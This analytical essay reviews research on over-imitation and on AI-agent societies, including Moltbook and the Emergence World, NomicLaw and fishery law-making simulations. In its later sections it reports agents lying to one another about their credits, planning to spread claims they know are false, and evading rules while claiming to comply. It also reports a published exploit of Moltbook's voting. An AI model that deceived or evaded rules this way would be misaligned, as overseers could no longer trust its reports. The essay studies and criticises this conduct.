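In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested whether copiers drop a useless step once they can see that it is useless. Young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary and children aged three and four watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The person first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier and did nothing, and then put it through an opening in the front to reach the reward. One version of the box was opaque, so watchers could not tell which action mattered, while the other was transparent and showed the barrier.

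The chimpanzees copied both actions with the opaque box, but with the transparent one they tended to skip the top hole and go straight for the reward. The children copied both actions with both boxes.

Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation, and they disagree about its cause. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) trained children to point out unnecessary actions, and in one experiment told them to do only what they had to. The children still copied the useless steps. The researchers concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary.

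When Kenward, Karlsson and Persson questioned five-year-olds for *Over-imitation Is Better Explained by Norm Learning than by Distorted Causal Learning* (2011), most did not say that the useless action was necessary, although most did say so of an action that was. They seemed to have learned that one ought to perform the useless action. In *Why Do Children Overimitate?* (2013), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy found that children also objected when a puppet left the useless action out, which fits their having learned a rule better than their having misunderstood what causes what.

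We therefore learn more from the transparent box about a copier who drops the useless step than about one who keeps it. The chimpanzees' change of method is good evidence that they were responding to what they could see of the causes. A child who keeps poking the top of the box may misunderstand it, or may understand it and be following a convention.

Copying everything can also be sensible. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, grating, washing and resting bitter cassava before they eat it. This removes the cyanide. Boiling alone takes away the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice no harm, while the remaining poison could damage her family's health over many years. She does better to copy her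 mother exactly than to judge for herself which steps matter. But this works only if the original method was good and she copies the steps that make it work.

European wealth was rather like the opaque box for villagers at Vailala in 1919. They could see the ships, flagpoles and dining tables, but not the factories, which were overseas. A tour of a cannery would have been the closest equivalent to a transparent box. If the villagers had taken down their own flagpoles afterwards, the most likely explanation would be that they had put them up out of mistaken belief. Keeping the poles might have meant that they were a protest, a demand for respect or, by then, simply part of the villagers' religion.

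## Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents

Researchers who study Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, can read many of the instructions the agents were following, because the site's operators published them as text files. Researchers could also check what the agents did after the operators changed a file. Observers at Vailala, by contrast, had to guess why people put up flagpoles.

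Moltbook copies Reddit, where people post in communities organized by subject, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, announced a religion and posted manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

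### A checklist every half hour

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's owner installs an add-on for Moltbook and confirms the registration by email and with a post on X, formerly Twitter. The add-on includes instructions for the agent to put a Moltbook visit on its list of recurring tasks. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through that list.

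From then on, the agent fetches a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server at every visit and follows the steps in it. It checks the feed of recent posts, may comment on one or write a post of its own, and stops until the next visit. Two other files describe what an agent can do on the site and what limits apply. In the first week the visits were at least four hours apart, and on 5 February the operators changed the interval to 30 minutes.

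Moltbook's operators can therefore change what more than 100,000 users do by editing one file, which no Reddit moderator can do. The agents visit because the checklist includes a visit, along with encouragement to "be the friend who shows up". They earn nothing by taking part.

People were only supposed to watch. But Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post under any agent's name.

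### Comments without conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments made between 27 January and 9 March. They conclude that Moltbook fully reproduces the form of social media but lacks its function.

The agents wrote a great deal but rarely answered one another. About 60 per cent of posts got no comments. In 85.6 per cent of threads with at least one comment, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4 per cent of them the post's author never commented. The first comment, if there was one, usually came within a minute. Almost all comments (97.3 per cent) received no upvotes.

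| Measure | Moltbook | Human figure used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threads in which the post's author commented | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Interactions between two users that went both ways (reciprocity) | 3.3% | 30–60% on Reddit, 22% on Twitter |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% on Reddit |

The human figures come from earlier studies that used other methods. The Twitter figure is for people who follow each other, whereas the Moltbook figure is for agents that responded to each other. The gaps are still too wide for such differences to explain easily, and Li found even lower reciprocity, 1.1 per cent, in a smaller sample. As a comparison for flatness, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that comments under a typical Reddit post go three levels deep, although about 60 per cent of the activity there is also at the top level.

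Posts on Moltbook had little to do with the names of the communities they appeared in. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into thirteen topics and found that only 12 of the 863 communities with at least ten posts kept to a subject. The travel community contained nothing about travel. One general community held 63.4 per cent of all posts, and it was the only one that appeared in the instruction files' examples.

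Some of the study's other measures are weaker. To show that comments ignore the posts above them, Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the two have only 3.2 per cent of their words in common, though elsewhere the paper gives 0.69 per cent. Neither figure means much without a human comparison, because a person who writes "I had this too, restarting fixed it" may share hardly a word with a long post about a broken tool. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6 per cent of cases, but it found that the comment supported the earlier message in 34.2 per cent, which is a high share if comments ignore the posts.

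The study also finds that a post's upvotes hardly depend on its length or on whether it contains a link. Votes could still depend on quality, since a long post may be a bad one. The figures for karma, the score an agent accumulates from votes, also conflict. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one user has everything, is 0.935 in one place and 0.966 in another. Both mean extreme inequality, so this discrepancy matters less than the one about shared words.

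In Moltbook's early days, a post's vote total did not show how many agents had voted for it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, list a post with a score of 730,718 from a period in which they counted 27,269 agents. One agent published working code that exploited a fault in the voting system by sending fifty votes at once. Because scores like these reflect a programming error, we cannot use them to judge whether agents would use a sound voting system to pick out good posts.

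### Whether agents need conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues judge Moltbook by what social networks do for people, such as maintaining relationships and building trust. An agent may not need either. It could read a post about a faulty tool, use the advice and leave without replying, as most people do when they find an answer on a forum. In that case, flat threads and absent authors wouldn't mean that Moltbook was failing.

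Votes and subject headings are different, because an agent also needs some way to find useful posts and avoid harmful ones, including malicious instructions that it may carry out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to identify the ten authors who had produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those ten had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Even if the classifier made many mistakes, voting did a poor job of filtering out harmful material.

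Moltbook was useful to people who wanted cryptocurrency. About 64 per cent of the posts in the general community (some 533,000) were automated claims to units of a new token, which their makers called minting. A minting post is like an entry in an account book and needs no reply. Such posts also distort the totals. Sixty per cent of all posts received no comments, but if no minting post received any, the figure for the remaining posts was about a third.

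A researcher could test whether Moltbook helps the agents' owners by giving two copies of an agent the same week of work and letting only one of them read the site. If that copy did no better than the other, its owner would have no reason to keep it on Moltbook, however many replies and upvotes the posts there received.

### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found six changes during the 40 days they studied. They treated each change as a natural experiment, comparing the seven days before it with the seven days after, or the four days after for the last change.

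| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
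| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; flagged spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist: reply on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, do not post only because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The paper concludes that hard constraints, such as caps and filters, change agents' behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. The evidence for this is much less clear-cut than the percentages suggest.

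The comment limit of 31 January was formally a hard constraint, but the server evidently did not enforce it against a group of four accounts. They wrote nearly all their comments on 5 February, when each should have stopped at 100. Li found that one of them, EnronEnjoyer, made 46,074 comments.

The caps on new agents had a clearer effect, but they cannot have worked exactly as written, because they allowed three posts on the first day and new agents went on to average 3.57. Nearly all of the 88 per cent fall in activity came from comments and other actions, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4, although the rules still allowed twenty comments. The caps alone could have caused this drop only if a few newcomers had been writing almost everything. The kind of agent joining may also have changed. In the week after the caps, 68,629 agents arrived, compared with 24,478 the week before,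 and many may have come only to mint tokens.

The 83 per cent fall in cryptocurrency posts is weak evidence that the filter worked, because other posts in the general community fell almost as much. Cryptocurrency's share of posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, which implies that posts on all other subjects, which the filter left alone, fell by about 79 per cent. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 356,389 minting posts on 9 February alone, so the week before the filter included a surge that was already passing. Later evidence for the filter is somewhat better, since cryptocurrency's share dropped to 15.1 per cent in the week before 25 February, but it then rebounded to 53.1 per cent.

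The same surge in minting posts probably explains much of the fall in the share of posts with comments after the heartbeat sped up. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that more frequent visits led agents to produce more posts than they could comment on. But so many minting posts, which invited no comment, would also have lowered the share steeply, whatever the interval between visits.

Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the maths puzzle a failure because spam and cryptocurrency posts increased after the operators introduced it. But their totals include posts still awaiting approval, whose share rose from 28.7 to 66.8 per cent. Multiplying the approved share by the daily volume gives about 7,300 approved posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it. The puzzle may therefore have kept most of the additional posts out of public view, as intended. Whether it helped depends on how many of the approved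 posts were spam.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that after the checklist was redesigned around 1 March, the share of comments with an upvote rose by 10.7 per cent in relative terms, from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The share of posts with an upvote fell slightly, from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent, although the checklist told agents to upvote both. The new checklist also made replying on one's own posts the first priority, but agents took part in 12.7 per cent of the threads they started, compared with 13.1 per cent before. Four days may have been too short for a change to appear. On these figures, though, two explicit steps in the checklist had almost no effect, while the largest fall in posting followed advice that the agents could have ignored. Part of that fall may have been the end of the surge that began on 25 February.

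Moltbook's operators could easily have learned far more about each new file's effects by sending it to a random half of the agents and leaving the others on the old one. The surges, new arrivals and other changes would then have affected both halves equally.

### What a better checklist could fix

Zerhoudi and colleagues use the six changes to divide the agents' behaviour into two kinds. Posting volume, spam, response speed and upvoting shifted when the files changed, so they attribute these to the instructions and think better instructions could improve them. The agents' flattering tone, similar vocabulary and nearly identical self-descriptions persisted throughout. The researchers attribute these traits to the language models and think new instructions alone are unlikely to fix them.

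None of the six changes was an instruction for agents to describe themselves differently or disagree more often, so the survival of these habits is little evidence of what would happen if a file addressed them directly. Agents' absence from the threads they start appears on both sides of the division. One passage attributes it to a missing step in the checklist, and another to a default of the model.

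A longer checklist could also make the site look better without making it more useful. Suppose the operators required every agent to upvote three comments per visit. Far fewer comments would go without an upvote, and Moltbook's numbers would look healthier next to Reddit's. But if the agents upvoted the first three comments they came to, they would be rubber-stamping. This would not be decoupling, because the agents would be doing exactly what the rules required. The votes would filter comments only if better comments received more of them and agents read those comments first.

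### Counting mentions of government and religion

Zhang and colleagues, who studied Moltbook's first nine days, report that agents spontaneously developed the institutions of human societies in three to five days instead of millennia. The researchers looked for these institutions by searching posts and comments for keywords. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of economy and 19,988 of religion, and paired these with human parallels such as political systems, markets and organised belief.

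Agents can mention governance without having even the form of an institution, just as people can when they complain about the government. The models learned from text that contains these words, so the words would turn up in any large sample of their writing. A fairer count would include a comparison group of agents that wrote just as much but never read one another's writing. If that group used the words equally often, the mentions on Moltbook would be no evidence of a society.

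Brach and colleagues trained a language model further on Moltbook posts and, for comparison, trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 36.6 per cent to as low as 18.7 per cent with the Moltbook posts and to about 21 per cent with the Reddit text. Without the Reddit comparison, the drop could have been mistaken for a danger specific to text written by agents.

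Crustafarianism, the religion that made headlines, came closer to an institution. It had five tenets, a lobster god named Lorb and a doctrine that compared consciousness to the moulting of a shell. Zhang and colleagues found that its community had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, out of more than 27,000 agents. They connect it with Émile Durkheim's idea that groups create beliefs to give themselves shared meaning, but leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs or were only reproducing patterns from their training text. One sign of shared belief would be an agent changing its behaviour because of a tenet, for example by refusing a task it had accepted before joining.

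The same paper contains strong evidence against its claim that a "stable society" existed from the fifth day onwards. Only 4.1 per cent of interacting pairs were reciprocal, 88.8 per cent of comments replied to the post rather than to another comment, and 47.3 per cent of communities became inactive within an hour of being created. The quarter of agents that wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38 per cent fewer partners than the next quarter. Zhang and colleagues call this an illusion of sociality. Their data also end on the ninth day, which further weakens the claim of stability.

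### Whether the agents affected one another

If Moltbook worked as a society, taking part should have changed its members. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using data up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar lists for posts on similar subjects, and then checked whether agents' posts became more like what others rewarded or wrote.

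For the first test, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and separated the highest-scoring from the lowest-scoring. If the agent learned from votes, its next ten posts should have been more like the successful ones. On average, the agents' posts moved no closer to them, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. For the second test, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another user's post. Its later posts were no more similar to that post than one would expect for a random post from the same day.

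The researchers also asked agents directly, in 45 posts across different communities, to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen posts got comments, and only one got recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. Regulars on a human forum can usually name a few well-known members, but they too might ignore a stranger who asked.

The two statistical tests are the best evidence that the agents had little influence on one another, because each compares its results with what chance would produce. They cover only agents that posted often, since the first test required at least twenty posts per agent. They would also miss small lessons, such as a useful command picked up from a comment, because these would not necessarily change the subjects an agent wrote about.

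Feng and colleagues, who followed the site for a month, reach a more favorable conclusion. They report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. The agents may have been responding to reward, but the operators also shortened the interval between visits on 5 February, so an agent whose most upvoted post came before that date would probably have posted more afterwards anyway. The finding does not contradict the tests by Li and colleagues, which measured what agents wrote about, not how much they wrote.

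Some agents also objected to the minting. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed it in ordinary language, in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and classed 305 of them as complaints. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations". Zerhoudi and colleagues reported finding no evidence of agents enforcing norms, but these complaints are at least the beginning of such evidence. They would count as enforcement only if they had made the minters stop or lose something. Igbo women who sat on a man, by comparison, stayed until he promised to behave. The agents could have penalized the minters with downvotes, but they hardly ever downvoted.

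### How much people were steering

Li tried to separate agents that acted by themselves from agents that people were directing. He reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will break the rhythm. He measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average length. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he classed the 15.3 per cent with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

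Regular visits do not produce regular posts, however, because the agent decides at each visit whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time. Even if nobody interferes, some gaps between its posts will last four hours and others a whole day. If *p* is the chance of posting, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), which here is 0.87. The agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. In the middle of Li's two weeks of data, visits also changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes, which could push the coefficient above 1 even for an agent nobody interfered with.

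Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of scripts that post in bursts. Of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their study, 99 had irregular gaps between actions. One account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person using a keyboard.

Li's main check on his method relies on the site's 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. When the site returned on 3 February, every agent needed new login details from its owner. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits the idea that people were actively running them. But elsewhere in the paper he writes that regular agents resumed first because they needed no manual work. These claims contradict each other, so the figure of 54.8 per cent is a poor estimate of how many agents people were steering.

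The evidence that some people ran many accounts at once is firmer. When two or more of the four accounts in EnronEnjoyer's group commented on the same post, their comments were typically twelve seconds apart. Together, the four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in the first part of Li's data. Zhang and colleagues found the same minting message 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, because almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent. But 71 per cent of those X accounts had no picture or description, so one person could easily have set up dozens of them.

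Li also found the first post on each of six themes that had made the site famous. None came from an agent he classed as autonomous, though his timing method has the same weakness here. One theme, agents writing fondly of "my human", had a simpler origin in Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

Crustafarianism began on 29 January with a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Li thinks the absurd tone suggests a human wrote it, but language models can produce absurd announcements with little prompting. Human authorship alone would not make the church an imitation, since agents could have adopted a religion that a person invented. Crustafarianism's share of posts and comments fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent after the shutdown.

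## Voting and law-making in simulated agent societies

Agents on Moltbook almost never voted against a post, and the votes had little effect. Researchers have built smaller societies in which agents vote on laws, and in some, the software carries out whatever they pass. One of these, Emergence World, drew attention in May 2026 because its simulated towns turned out so differently. In one town, no crimes were recorded and the agents, like those on Moltbook, rarely voted against anything. In another, all the agents died within about four days.

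### Five towns under one constitution

The company Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the design in a technical paper, *Emergence World*. Each agent had a role, such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist, and could use more than 120 tools, including tools to punch another agent, steal its credits and set fire to a building. Agents needed credits to restore their energy, which drained constantly, and they died if it reached zero. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, and only the language model differed. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four.

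Agents made laws at the town hall. Any agent could submit a proposal, which passed if 70 per cent of the agents supported it. A separate language model, acting as town hall administrator, carried out the proposals that passed, for example by amending the constitution, adding a new tool or deleting an agent. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a shorter company report on the same experiment, describes how an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

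| Town's model | Share of votes in favour | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55–85% | 683 | 12 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55–85% | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes cast | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | Near 55% | 352 | 15 | 3 |

The company's report counts successful punches, thefts and arson as crimes. The technical paper accounts for only 237 crimes in the mixed town, and neither document explains why the counts differ.

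In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. They passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Emergence AI sees a "rubber-stamp dynamic" in the voting, because the agents took part eagerly but rarely disagreed.

### Counting the votes

The voting rules could explain why ten agents cast an average of only 5.7 votes per proposal. The software counted the proposer's support automatically and passed a proposal as soon as six others agreed. A proposal that nobody opposed would therefore receive exactly six votes, and the last three agents would have no chance to vote.

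About seven of the 332 votes in the whole run, or two per cent, were against. The other 325 or so could have passed at most 54 of the 58 proposals, so at least four did not pass. A proposal failed only after four agents had voted against it, so opponents probably defeated no more than one. The others that did not pass may have lapsed or still been open when the run ended.

Closing the vote early cannot have hidden much opposition here. Suppose three of the nine voters had opposed every proposal and all nine had voted in random order. On average, 2.6 of the three opponents would have voted before the sixth supporter did, for a total of about 150 opposing votes across 58 proposals. Opponents could have avoided being counted only by staying away from the town hall, and the constitution treated not taking part as a breach of civic duty.

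### A rubber stamp or an agreement

Agents could reach a 98 per cent approval rate by approving proposals without scrutiny or by proposing only sensible things. They had some reason to be careful about what they proposed, because an accepted proposal restored their "influence", one of the needs the designers had given them.

The agents may also have settled their differences before they voted, since they could comment on proposals, lobby one another and revise their own proposals. An Igbo village assembly might also have looked like a rubber stamp to someone who saw only the end, after the long discussion. Emergence AI has released logs of the votes and tool calls, so a researcher could check how often proposals changed before they passed. Twelve laws in a day leave less time for negotiation, although language models write quickly.

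The agents' prompt makes the lack of dissent look less like healthy agreement. The designers told every agent to weigh pros and cons and not to "simply vote 'for' everything", and they told the conflict mediator to force the issue whenever the others agreed too easily. Ten agents still cast only about seven votes against in fifteen days. This favours the company's reading only modestly, because an agent that follows such a prompt should still vote for a good law.

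Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate between 55 and 85 per cent as healthy, but they give no evidence for that range. The Gemini town fell within it and had 683 crimes. The researchers also class the Claude town as "stable deliberative governance", but a town could meet all their criteria for this label without any deliberation. The criteria are frequent use of the town hall, lasting additions to the rules, a surviving population and few violations.

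The laws may have contributed little to the peace in the Claude town. GPT-5-mini's agents cast no votes and committed only two crimes, though all of them died within a week because they neglected their energy. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents lived under different laws and among much more violent neighbours, but they committed only three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, after a neighbour twice burned down its home and the library.

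Claude's own disposition therefore probably explains most of the order. Surroundings mattered more for Grok, whose agents committed violations in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The mixed town's laws could explain the drop, but so could having fewer other Grok agents to retaliate against.

Agents in the Claude town were also less honest than its crime figure suggests. Some told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, while the town's ledger showed they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, although one lie sent to five agents counts as five. Their classifier flagged no violations in the first nine days, so the lying apparently began after the agents had been passing laws for more than a week. The paper is inconsistent about whether the town's original rules prohibited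 deception.

### What the laws did

Akkil and colleagues counted the new constitutional articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. They do offer one hint that the articles on testable claims had an effect. In eleven further messages in the Claude town, agents planned to spread claims they knew to be false, as declared experiments to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues say the articles rewarded such experiments, so articles meant to make claims more reliable may have encouraged some agents to publish false ones.

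One law in the mixed town clearly failed. The surviving agents voted to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and the two Claude agents published a letter to Lux titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". An inspector who read only the town hall's records would have counted the law as a success.

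Nearly all this evidence comes from Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, and the figures describe one representative run of each town. The company reports that other runs were broadly similar, and it makes no causal claims about the models. Every town had a town hall, so nobody can compare the Claude agents with identical agents that had no means of making laws. Press coverage did not add an independent check. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeated the company's figures and mistakenly described all 332 votes as votes in favour.

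In the essay *Language models (LLMs) are not tools. They are cultural fossils*, Lerer objects that the 98 per cent could reflect the model, the environment, the town's norms or all three. He ran his own simulations with three models, under rules that became more contradictory and harder to reform at each level. Agents running on Claude sought changes from within the system at every level. Agents running on Qwen and Mistral evaded the most rigid set of rules every time, and the Mistral agents usually claimed to be complying.

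These results fit the idea that models bring different dispositions to the same rules. But they come from one author's account of his own experiment, which relies on an index of rigidity he devised. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could use its results to explain the Claude town.

### Ten copies of one voter

All the agents in the Claude town ran on the same model, which limits how much one can learn about a proposal's quality from their votes. Suppose a tax law has a loophole that Claude tends to overlook. If one agent misses it, the other nine probably will too, so ten votes in favour provide almost no more evidence that the law is sound than one vote does.

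Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose each of *n* voters estimates how good a proposal is, with an error whose variance is σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*, so ten voters reduce the variance to a tenth. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting that equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the number of independent voters who would do equally well:

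*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten voters and a correlation of 0.9, *m* is 10/9.1, or about 1.1. Adding voters hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. A hundred voters would raise it only to 1.11. With ten voters, *m* is 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.1.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption for illustration. Nobody can calculate the real value from the 98 per cent, because voters agree just as much when they are all wrong as when they are all right. To measure it, a researcher would have to give the agents proposals of known quality, including some bad ones, and check whether they made their mistakes on the same proposals. The agents' different roles and memories should make them somewhat more independent than ten fresh copies of the model.

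The formula also applies only to votes about what is true or what would work. People vote to express their interests too. If a tax takes credits from the explorer and gives them to the engineer, the two have reason to vote opposite ways even if they are copies of one model, so it makes sense to count both votes.

### Laws that do nothing

Copies of one model can also disagree, especially when each has something to gain. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had agents play a law-making game inspired by Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they go. In each round, every agent proposed a law to address a problem in AI governance, argued for it, and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agent whose law won got ten points. Hota and Jokinen tested ten open-source models, first in groups of five copies of the same model and then in a group with one agent from each model.

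In groups made up of copies of one model, Llama2 agents voted for themselves in 87 per cent of rounds and Qwen3 agents in 74 per cent. In the mixed group, the rates ranged from 3 to 44 per cent. Five copies that each vote for themselves are all following the same rule, even though they look like a divided assembly, and their votes are almost no evidence of which law is best.

Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models reduces self-support and produces richer deliberation. But the mixed group was also twice as large. An agent voting at random would choose itself 20 per cent of the time in a group of five and 10 per cent in a group of ten. Group size could therefore account for some of the smaller differences, though not for a self-support rate of 87 per cent.

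Group size entirely explains another of Hota and Jokinen's results. They report that agents used 25 per cent of the possible voting links between them in groups of copies and 11 per cent in the mixed group, and they interpret this as denser support among copies. But each agent casts one vote, so however the agents vote, five agents always use five of twenty possible links (25 per cent) and ten agents use ten of ninety (11 per cent).

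In the mixed group, DeepSeek-R1 won most often, with 21 of 120 rounds, while 30 rounds had no winner. Winning brought points but changed nothing else. Rehm (2026) notes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that nobody executes the laws NomicLaw's agents choose. He makes a similar point about Democracy-in-Silico, a 2025 simulation by Srinivasan and Patapati in which agents hold elections without executable consequences. Such simulations can show how agents argue and form alliances, but not whether an agent would still vote for its own tax law if it had to pay the tax.

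### Laws that depend on obedience or a judge

In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, an experiment that put large groups of agents into the video game Minecraft and included tests of tax rules and amendments to them. Akkil and colleagues write that the agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. They class the project's governance as "soft norms", in contrast to Emergence World, where a vote could change the simulation irreversibly.

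When agents can refuse to pay a tax, researchers can test whether they choose to follow the tax law, which they couldn't do if the tax were collected automatically. If agents vote to halve the rate and then pay half as much, the vote has changed what they pay because they were willing to follow the new rule. To be sure the vote caused the drop, a researcher would also need a group whose tax law stayed the same, because payments might have fallen anyway.

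*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates courts and punishments, but the agents do not vote on the laws they live under. A language model acts as the legislature. At set intervals, it reviews the disputes agents have brought, especially those where a court found no existing law that applied, and decides whether to create, change or remove a rule. Language models also decide cases and set penalties. The researchers can add a chance of corruption, which sometimes alters the verdict.

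Wang and colleagues used this system to simulate conflicts between workers and employers who exploit them. Employers kept trying to evade the law, and lawmakers kept responding. Workers fared better under a legal system that was transparent, worked well and adapted to new cases. Comparing workers' welfare under different legal systems comes closer to testing function than counting new laws would, but it does not show what laws the workers would have enacted themselves.

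In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the threat of punishment. They created 10,000 agents with profiles based on statistics from four countries, and gave each one chance to commit a crime, such as shoplifting or hitting someone with a bottle in a bar. When they told the agents that people rarely got into trouble for the crime, many more chose to commit it. Crime fell as the described punishment became more severe.

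Their claim that the simulated crime rates largely match real ones is weaker. Qwen2.5 came close in three of the countries, but with LLaMA3.3, 36 per cent of agents in one country committed assault, where the official rate was 0.01 per cent. The comparison would be doubtful even if the numbers matched, because the simulation put every agent in a tempting situation, such as a bar fight. Official rates are crimes per head of population, and most people are not in such a situation.

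### Laws that run as code

Rehm, a researcher at Meta, built GovSim-SelfGovern on GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery and must avoid emptying it. The agents in his version write laws as computer programs, which makes the laws binding. In an earlier study of the same fishery, Faulkner and colleagues let agents elect a leader, but the leader could only guide the discussion, and each agent still chose its own catch.

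In Rehm's version, the fish left in the lake after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 fish can therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely. The five agents each need seven fish a round, so together they need 35. An agent that catches too few draws on its savings. When those run out, it leaves the game permanently, which Rehm treats as starvation.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. The software first runs each proposal on a copy of the game and sends any faulty program back for repair. The agents then see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves, the software runs the law in every later round, so no agent can ignore it.

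Rehm compared these groups with others that could talk but not make laws. He ran eight models five times under each condition, so each cell of the table covers 40 games. A group counted as surviving intact if it lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, even if it had expelled members.

| Fish the lake can supply each round | Survived intact without laws | Survived intact with laws |
|---|---|---|
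| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws appear to have helped when there was enough for everyone. The groups with laws survived in 30 games, compared with 21 for the groups without them. This difference was statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but not after Rehm corrected for having made six comparisons (p = .211). The result is promising, but more games are needed to test it.

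The laws made no clear difference when fish were scarce. A lake that supplies 28 fish a round can feed four agents, so a group that kept the lake full could survive by expelling one member early. Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Across the three versions of the lake, they enacted about a third of proposed catch limits and a quarter of proposed welfare laws, but only 1.6 per cent of proposed expulsion laws whose summary named the agent to be expelled.

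These agents enacted only 531 of 2,171 proposals and treated different kinds of law very differently, so they were not approving proposals automatically. They also considered their own interests. Qwen 3.5 122B's agents, for example, supported their own expulsion laws 85 per cent of the time when the summary named someone else, but only 3 per cent when it named them.

Rehm calls the vote a bottleneck that doomed the fishery, but some of the rejected laws were drastic. In the harshest version, 118 expulsion laws named the agents to be expelled. Of these, 91 would have expelled at least two agents at once, and the agents passed only one of those 91. Voting against such a law was reasonable if the lake was still healthy, since the group didn't need to go that far, and if the lake was already nearly empty, even a drastic law may have come too late.

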